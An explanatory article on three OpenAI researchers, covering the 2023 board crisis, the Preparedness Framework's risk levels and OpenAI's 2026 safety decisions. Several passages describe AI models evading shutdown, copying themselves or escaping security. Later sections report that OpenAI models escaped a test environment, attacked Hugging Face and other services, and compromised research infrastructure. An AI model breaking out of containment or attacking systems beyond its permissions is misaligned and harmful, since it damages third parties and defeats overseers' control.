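# Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor: the OpenAI researchers who resigned with Sam Altman in November 2023

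## Who are the three researchers, and why did they quit with Altman?

Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor are computer scientists known for their work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the three resigned that night. Altman was reinstated within days, and all three returned. Pachocki has been OpenAI's chief scientist since May 2024, and in September 2026 he publicly called for AI companies to slow down. His call makes the resignations harder to interpret than they seemed at the time, because early reports described the firing as a dispute between caution and speed, with Altman on the side of speed.

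Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 and led research on its bot for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The bot learned by playing enormous numbers of games against copies of itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Sidor, who was already at the company, worked on it with Pachocki, as did Greg Brockman, a co-founder who later became OpenAI's president. OpenAI later wrote that it had learned from the Dota work in 2017 that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company became convinced at about the same time that progress would come from scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power.

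Both researchers then worked on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Pachocki helped oversee its development, and Altman made him director of research in October 2023.

Madry was an MIT professor known for research on how small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a machine-learning system. Madry took leave from the university and joined OpenAI in May 2023, and by the autumn was running its new Preparedness team, set up to assess catastrophic risks from the company's models.

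In mid-2023 Pachocki and Sidor saw results from a research project called RLSlow, which are relevant to what the two believed when they quit. The project concerned what people now call reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. During training, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps that led to good outcomes more likely. Models trained this way learn to check their own work and to abandon a failing approach and try another. They write more before answering, and their answers improve.

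The results gave the team confidence that it could scale this method up. Pachocki recalls spending that night at the office with Sidor, trying to take in the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people to it, rather than thinking about products or benchmark scores. That prospect is frightening because no one has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend and by human values. Pachocki wrote down this recollection three years later, in an essay arguing for caution, so it is weaker evidence about 2023 than a note from the time would be. If the memory is accurate, Pachocki and Sidor were already alarmed by their own results some months before they resigned with Altman.

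### From the firing to the reinstatement

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were founders: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley of the Rand Corporation. According to a New York Times reconstruction, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman on 16 November, on a video call that lasted 15 minutes. They told him at about noon the next day.

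The board's only public reason for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI declined to explain what the lack of candour had been about. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but hoped to keep him as president. He resigned within hours.

That afternoon the directors spoke by phone to about 15 executives in a conference room. They said Altman had lied to the board, but that they could not give details for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a coup. The executives demanded that the board resign that night and said they would all leave if it didn't. When the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's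 mission.

The three researchers resigned that night. The Information's *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* (2023) first reported the resignations, citing several people with knowledge of the situation. They said Pachocki, Madry and Sidor, a seven-year veteran of the company, had told associates that they had resigned. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, Pachocki left late on Friday, soon after Brockman.

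On Saturday more than two dozen supporters gathered at Altman's house to lobby for his return. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board had named interim chief executive, joined them and told the directors that she could not continue in the role. Talks broke down on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace her. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor were to join them there.

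By Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal, and by the 22nd Altman was chief executive again, without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

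Pachocki, Madry and Sidor returned to OpenAI after Altman was reinstated, but there is little record of how they came back. The Times accounted for every board seat in the settlement but did not report when any of the three resumed work or on what terms.

### Loyalty and protest

The Times also did not quote any of the three on why they left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), published on the day of the firing, has nothing from them either. Pachocki's essay skips from the night at the office to the present day without mentioning the resignation. Any account of their motives is therefore an inference from the timing, the people they worked with, and what others have said about the quarrel.

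The simplest explanation is that they quit out of loyalty. The Times described the three as allies of Altman. Pachocki and Sidor had worked with Brockman since the Dota days, and Pachocki had a new title thanks to Altman. The three quit soon after Brockman and were ready to follow both men to Microsoft. Bloomberg reported on the Friday that Altman would probably start another company and work with former OpenAI employees, so they may have expected to keep working with many of the same colleagues at a new company. Loyalty explains Madry's resignation less well than the other two, since Madry had been at OpenAI for about six months and the evidence that Madry was an ally is mostly the resignation itself.

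They may also have been protesting how the board acted. The directors had worked in secret, told Altman only after removing him, and refused to give details to the company's executives. Sutskever himself later testified that the removal had been rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. He was questioned under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against Altman and OpenAI. A partial copy of the testimony is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025).

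It is hard to tell whether the three resigned out of loyalty to Altman or in protest at the board. A loyal colleague would have left whatever the board's reasons were, while a protester might have stayed on hearing good ones, but the board never gave reasons that would have tested this. The three resigned on Friday night, before there was a staff letter or an offer from Microsoft, so pressure from colleagues and the promise of a job cannot explain their decision, though they may explain some of the 700 signatures on Monday.

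### The quarrel over Pachocki's promotion

Another account puts Pachocki at the centre of the crisis. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and other Microsoft executives what he called "our best understanding" of events. Scott wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues, including Pachocki's promotion, which had hurt Sutskever. The email later surfaced in public records, and Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprinted it.

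Scott was well placed to hear about events at OpenAI, as Murati had phoned him minutes before the board announced the firing. But he did not work there, and he was helping Microsoft's communications chief with a timeline while Microsoft was backing Altman's return. An explanation that reduced the firing to one director's wounded pride suited Microsoft. The email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leadership believed that weekend, but its account of Sutskever's feelings is second-hand.

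Anonymous sources gave reporters much the same account. Two told the Times that the promotion moved Pachocki from a position below Sutskever to one alongside him. In a later reconstruction, the paper reported that Sutskever had taken the promotion as a slight, but did not name the promoted researcher. Two people said that Sutskever had told several directors he might quit, and that the directors understood this as a demand to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he threatened to quit "categorically false". Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had shrunk a month before the firing.

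Sworn testimony supports part of this. Before the vote, Sutskever wrote the three outside directors a 52-page memo, at their request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He summed up a section about Pachocki as Altman lying, undermining Murati and Sutskever, and "pitting Jakub against Ilya". When a lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

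Sutskever knew directly only what Altman had said to him, and must have learned from somebody else what Altman had said to Pachocki. The memo as a whole relied heavily on Murati, who supplied most or all of its screenshots. Sutskever accepted her word without checking with the other people involved. He told the lawyers that the affair had since taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

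The dates also fit poorly with the rivalry account. Sutskever testified that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So he was considering it long before the October promotion, which may have sharpened the conflict or influenced when he acted, but cannot have started the conflict.

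All of this helps explain why the board fired Altman more than why anyone resigned over it. Pachocki may have left because staying would have meant answering to a board on which Sutskever, until recently his superior, had just helped remove Altman, who was behind Pachocki's promotion. That is a reasonable conjecture, but still a conjecture. Sutskever's memo complained about Altman's conduct toward both him and Pachocki, so it does not establish a personal feud between the two scientists. Nor does it give Sidor and Madry a reason to leave, unless they left for Pachocki's sake.

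### Was the firing about safety?

Madry's reason for quitting matters most because he led the team that judged how dangerous OpenAI's models might become. If the board had removed Altman for neglecting that danger, one might have expected Madry to side with the board.

Some of the first reports did describe the firing in those terms. A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop the technology, how to sell it and how to limit its harms. The Information took the three resignations as a sign of long-standing divisions at OpenAI over safety practices. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, for everyone's benefit. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could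 signal a shift in focus*, took those remarks as implicit confirmation of a dispute about safety. This was the outlet's inference, since Sutskever did not accuse Altman of anything specific in the remarks it quoted.

OpenAI denied this in a message to employees on Saturday morning, which the Times saw. The company said the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or over OpenAI's practices in finance, business, safety, security or privacy. This leaves open the possibility of a disagreement about pace or a charge of dishonesty about safety. The message could not have influenced the three researchers, who had resigned the night before.

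Testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit fits the message fairly well. Toner told the court there had been "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026) and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Murati testified that her issue with Altman was the chaos he created and had nothing to do with safety, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Sutskever came closest to the safety account. In testimony quoted in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal" and counted creating safe AGI among such goals.

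Safety does come up in the details, usually in allegations that Altman had been dishonest about it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, and that what he once thought he knew about it had come from other people.

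Toner's testimony makes it unlikely that a single alarming discovery triggered the firing. Journalists reported on 22 November 2023 that staff had warned the board about a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, in a project called Q*, shortly before it fired Altman. If true, this would be striking given what Pachocki and Sidor had seen that summer, but Pachocki does not connect RLSlow with the firing.

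Madry's resignation is weak evidence about whether Altman was running OpenAI safely. When Madry resigned that Friday night, the board had offered one sentence about candour and no evidence. He may have thought the safety case against Altman was wrong, may never have heard one, or may have feared that a collapsing OpenAI would be more dangerous than an intact one under Altman. The available evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others. But his resignation does undercut the idea that people at OpenAI took sides according to how much they worried about AI. Sutskever had set up a team that July to keep future superintelligent systems under control, and Madry ran the team assessing catastrophic risk. They ended Friday on opposite sides, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

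## What did Madry do at Preparedness, and what has Madry done since?

Madry went back to running the Preparedness team. On 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's reinstatement, OpenAI published the rules the team would work by. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets out which safeguards a model must have, depending on what it can do, before the company releases it or makes it more capable. The rules cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. This definition includes both human extinction and a severe enough cyberattack.

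The team's job was to test each model for dangerous abilities, monitor how people misused released models, and forecast future dangers. It was to report every month to OpenAI's leadership and board. OpenAI wrote in the Framework that the scientific study of catastrophic risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". The Framework was issued in the company's name, so it is good evidence of the team's purpose, but not of how likely Madry himself thought a catastrophe was.

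### Four dangers and two scores

The team tracked four kinds of danger: hacking; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, a model's ability to carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI included autonomy because a model that can act alone might evade attempts to shut it down, copy itself elsewhere, or do AI research. OpenAI feared that this last ability could set off runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. The team also had to look for dangers not yet on the list.

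Each danger had four levels. Low meant the danger was not yet a significant problem. For example, a model rated Low for CBRN gave a would-be weapon-maker about as much help as textbooks and search engines. The table paraphrases the main tests for the other three levels.

| Danger | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time a key task takes | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Does this across all software, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal |
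| CBRN | Helps experts make a known weapon | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, or helps an expert invent a new one | Helps anyone make a known weapon, or helps an expert invent a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing | Is as persuasive as a person who can sway a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
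| Autonomy | Completes chains of tasks and obtains resources, such as a rented server | Does open-ended programming that brings self-improvement significantly closer | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely by itself |

The team scored every model twice, once before OpenAI added safeguards and once after. For the first score, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, using prompts and extra training tailored to each kind of misuse. That score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the model against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model's overall score was its highest in any category.

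### One model under the 2023 rules

Suppose OpenAI is halfway through training a new model and has more than doubled the effective computing power behind it since the last tests. That increase is enough to require new tests. For the biology test, Madry's team makes a special copy of the model, trains it further on biology and leaves out anything that would make it refuse. The team then asks students who have taken one introductory biology course to write instructions for making a known pathogen. Half get the model and a search engine, and the other half get only the search engine. The students with the model do far better, so the model scores High for CBRN. Its overall score is also High, even though it scores lower in every other category, because the highest score counts.

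OpenAI can keep training this model, but it must tighten its security to prevent theft, and it cannot release the model yet. The team and its colleagues propose safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or offering it only to laboratories that OpenAI trusts. The team then tests the protected version, again trying to get the most dangerous help it can. If the students still succeed, the score stays at High and the model stays inside the company. If only experts gain anything, the score drops to Medium and OpenAI may release the model.

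Some months later the team forecasts that the next version will reach Critical, because it could guide someone with no training. OpenAI must then have safeguards that bring the score down to High by the time the model reaches that level, or stop making it more capable, though work to make it safer could continue. OpenAI would also need dependable evidence that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

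All of this depends on the tests finding what the model can do. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, the team finds a better way to prompt the model and now forecasts that the hacking risk will reach Critical within six months. A low score can mean that a model is harmless or that nobody has yet found the right prompt.

Madry's team also could not block a release by itself. Its findings went to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made a recommendation. As chief executive, Altman then made the decision or chose someone else to make it, and either could act without the group. The board could reverse the decision, but its new directors had an obvious reason to use that power sparingly, because the attempt to remove Altman had failed a month earlier.

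OpenAI assessed GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024, during Madry's time at Preparedness. The advisory group recommended rating it borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). That made it Medium overall even before safeguards, so OpenAI could release it.

### The 2025 revision and the first Critical model

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, nine months after Madry had left the team. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes three tracked dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Framework and now deals with it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, along with models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly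 in tests.

The new rules kept only the High and Critical levels and replaced the second score with a judgement about safeguards. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical one must have them during development too. The rules also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and first satisfy itself that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

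Outsiders could hold OpenAI to Madry's version more easily, because it barred the release of a model that still scored High after safeguards. This advantage was limited, since deciding that a model had fallen from High to Medium also took judgement. The update also dropped a promise to test versions of a model with extra training in dangerous subjects, which was a clearer loss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of dropping that promise quietly.

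A harsher critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), argues that the Framework requests evaluations but requires none, and lets the chief executive decide whether they happen. It also says the Framework does not prioritise 21 of the 24 categories in a standard catalogue of AI risks. That count is weak evidence of negligence, because OpenAI never meant the Framework to cover every harm. The point about the chief executive is stronger, and much of it also applies to the 2023 version.

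No model reached Critical until September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then judged them sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

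The rating does not correspond exactly to one on the 2023 scale. One of the two tests for Critical used to require a model to break into all software projects. It now requires breaking into many well-defended critical systems, which is easier. The other test, carrying out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal, has hardly changed. Under the original rules, OpenAI would also have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's rating two levels, to Medium, before releasing it.

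### Promotion or removal?

Madry led the team for less than a year. On 23 July 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had moved him to another job and had told staff the week before. In its headline, The Information called this a removal and described Madry as a onetime ally of Altman. OpenAI told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. A person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

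Altman gave a more flattering account on X that day, Kaur and Biswas reported in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. He wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Madry did not immediately answer Reuters's request for comment.

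These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Running Preparedness was a public role with a published rulebook, and a research project inside OpenAI was bound to be less visible. But reasoning was important research at OpenAI. Work on it had kept Pachocki and Sidor at the office overnight a year earlier, and Pachocki was now chief scientist. If they were right about where it led, Madry was moving closer to the company's most consequential research. He also kept some involvement in safety. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, described AI safety as a related part of the new job, and Madry later co-wrote papers on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a reasoning model's written steps to detect bad intentions or cheating.

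Madry's move could have been bad for safety at OpenAI even if it was good for him. A former senior employee later called it particularly alarming, and said that Madry had at one point been the only person there in a safety role with any power. The remark was anonymous, but it is consistent with other events at the time. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on control of future superintelligent systems, had both left in May, and OpenAI had disbanded that team. OpenAI had also created a Safety and Security Committee that month to advise the board on critical safety decisions, with Madry as a member, but two months later it took him off the team that did the testing.

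US senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns" within a week of Madry's reassignment. The timing made the reassignment look worse, but it isn't evidence that one caused the other. OpenAI was under scrutiny from senators and the press over safety when it changed the head of Preparedness, and its public explanation was a few lines about unifying the work.

### Preparedness after Madry

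The team's leadership kept changing after Madry. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and by April 2025 Quiñonero Candela had given up the post to work on healthcare applications as a self-described intern. OpenAI spread the team's work across several groups and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and warned that it would be "a stressful job", as Rogelberg reported. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

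The two sides disagree more about the arrangement's name than its substance. OpenAI said that it had separate research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study the implications of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI still has people doing the work, but Madry's old job of running one team responsible for all of it appears to no longer exist.

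There is a reasonable case for the change, since specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner and be harder to ignore. The assessments also continued, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical about a month after the reported break-up. But under the 2023 Framework the team also had to look for dangers outside the listed categories, and it is less clear who does that when each leader has one subject. The change also came at an awkward time, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

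### Departure and return

Madry had left OpenAI by then, having announced on 21 May 2026 that he was leaving for a new venture on the economic implications of AI. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, relaying a report from The Verge, said that OpenAI had moved him to reasoning "last summer". The move was actually in July 2024, so Madry had spent nearly two years in research after leaving Preparedness, more than twice as long as he had spent running it. The wrong date makes it look as though he quit soon after losing the safety job, and so makes it seem more likely than it was that he left in protest.

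Madry was away for five months. On 23 October 2026, La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Pachocki, and linked his return to growing concern about the advance of AI. The Hugging Face attack had become public in July, and Pachocki had expressed the same concern publicly in September.

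## What have Pachocki and Sidor done at OpenAI since 2024?

On 14 May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Altman told staff he was very confident that Pachocki would lead them to "rapid and safe progress" towards AGI that benefits everyone. Pachocki had been chief scientist for more than two years when Madry came back to work with him.

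Sutskever publicly endorsed the choice. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and named Pachocki among the leaders he was backing. People who leave a company tend to be gracious, so this is only modest evidence against a lasting feud between the two over the 2023 promotion. By contrast, TIME reported that Jan Leike, who resigned within hours of Sutskever, accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

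Two weeks later the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five staff experts, including Pachocki and Madry. Pachocki served for less than four months, until OpenAI reorganised the committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced that it would become an independent body of the board with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other three members were also outside directors.

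The change removed an awkward overlap, because the committee had just reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1, and Pachocki had helped lead the research behind it. OpenAI did not say whether he took part in the review.

Altman did not specify in his announcement what the chief scientist decides. In practice, Pachocki appears to set the long-term direction of research and explain it in public, while Mark Chen, the chief research officer, organises the teams. Neither was given the final decision on releasing a model, which the 2023 Preparedness Framework assigned to Altman, subject to the board.

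### Reasoning models and Sidor's part in them

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, a little over a year after the RLSlow results. It used reinforcement learning, the same kind of graded practice as in RLSlow, to train the o1 models to reason in a chain of thought. The company expected this to help with safety too, because a model that reasons can consider the safety rules before answering a risky request. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could also use and combine tools while they worked.

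The OpenAI credits for o1 list seven people as leaders of the reasoning research, including Sidor, Pachocki and Chen, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge. They also name Sutskever as a foundational contributor.

Little else is on record about Sidor since 2024. In August 2025, he and Pachocki appeared on an episode of OpenAI's podcast, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), which introduced Sidor simply as a researcher and included a segment on medicine, AI safety and alignment.

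### The automated AI researcher

Pachocki's main goal for OpenAI's research is an automated AI researcher, a system that carries out AI research projects by itself. In October 2025 the company said it would have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and the full researcher by March 2028.

Pachocki discussed the plan with MIT Technology Review in March 2026. According to Velikov's summary in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the intern would independently do tasks that take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps) and would work on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki did not expect AI to match people in every way by 2028, but argued that it could still transform research.

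OpenAI was already concentrating its resources on language models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the company had refused or cut funding for researchers working on other things. After Tworek left, Chen said OpenAI was excited about "advancing work toward an automated scientist". Improving ChatGPT was also a motive, since Altman had called for it in a "code red" memo in December 2025.

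On 6 September 2026, the day Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI said it had met the first target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition seems less demanding than Velikov's summary, which describes an independent worker, although human interns take direction too. OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and took the measurements itself.

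Its own data suggest that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, agents had successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of them. Those tasks are also much shorter than the few days of work in the definition.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI's most quoted figure was that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one agent. A researcher working an eight-hour day would reach that ratio by running four agents for 6.2 hours each, and would nearly reach it by running one agent for 24 hours, which is three agent-workdays.

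The ratio therefore measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug counts as much as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the ratio as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI had not measured output.

The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these sums at the prices it charges outside customers, so they are not what the work cost the company. The investor Tom Tunguz, reading OpenAI's charts, put the median at $14 a day in late March, which would mean a more than fortyfold rise in under five months. Some people ran large numbers of agents, while the typical researcher used far fewer. The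 figures count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

Even useful work by agents may speed up research less than these numbers suggest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, because the other half hasn't changed. It therefore finishes less than twice as fast. OpenAI also warned that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its metrics.

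Other figures in the post come closer to measuring research progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than before. Agents generally succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January, but an AI system judged whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

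This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents, but much weaker evidence about how quickly its science is advancing. The evidence is weakest for the abilities most important to the 2028 goal. Kahn described the full researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, but high-level planning was still only a tiny share of what agents produced in August. People chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

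### Safety moves into research

In July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

Chen announced the change in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which put more demands on safety. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

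The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported the criticism that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, and noted that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years before. Chen's argument is strongest for dangers that arise during training, which a check just before launch would catch too late. The critics are more persuasive when safety staff want to stop something that their own managers want to finish. Glaese's position combined both responsibilities, so a dispute between the two might never reach anyone outside research.

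After this reorganisation, Glaese reported to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary by aidatumpoint. Pachocki did not take direct charge of safety, but it now belonged to the organisation whose direction he set. The company soon had to decide how much of its research to stop.

### The Hugging Face attack and the August halt

That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The models also broke into four other services, which the company did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

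On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, and it restricted work on the model further. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

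Glaese said in an interview at the time that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Harrison Dupré called the halt indefinite, but OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, and said it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

Pachocki helped present the pause to the press, telling reporters that work should begin on ways for AI companies and governments to coordinate such slowdowns. OpenAI also adopted a stricter rule that staff must pause training or a test if its monitoring raises an alarm they cannot identify as false within 30 minutes.

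Restricting one model does not necessarily slow a company down, according to OpenAI's figures. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved much of the spare capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total in the work OpenAI analysed hardly changed. By contrast, the July pause sharply reduced the computing power going into reinforcement learning while teams adapted to a more secure system.

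### A resignation and three firings

Despite these changes, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. He cited the models that had gone rogue in testing, and argued that AI companies needed the slow planning and layers of backup used in nuclear power stations.

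OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had also just cancelled the launch of a newer Astra model that had failed its safety tests. That decision supports OpenAI's claim that it will hold a model back. But Robinson was complaining more broadly about how the company worked between such decisions.

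In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had fired three other safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Each gave a different account, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety" over its short-term corporate interests.

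OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge the charge. The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, also have their own reputations to defend. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, they acknowledged that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, at least, may therefore have honestly disagreed with OpenAI about what those policies allowed.

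Much of this criticism concerns OpenAI as a whole. Robinson objected to the pace of its launches, which Pachocki did not control alone. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, left that year, but their exits are also weak evidence about Pachocki in particular.

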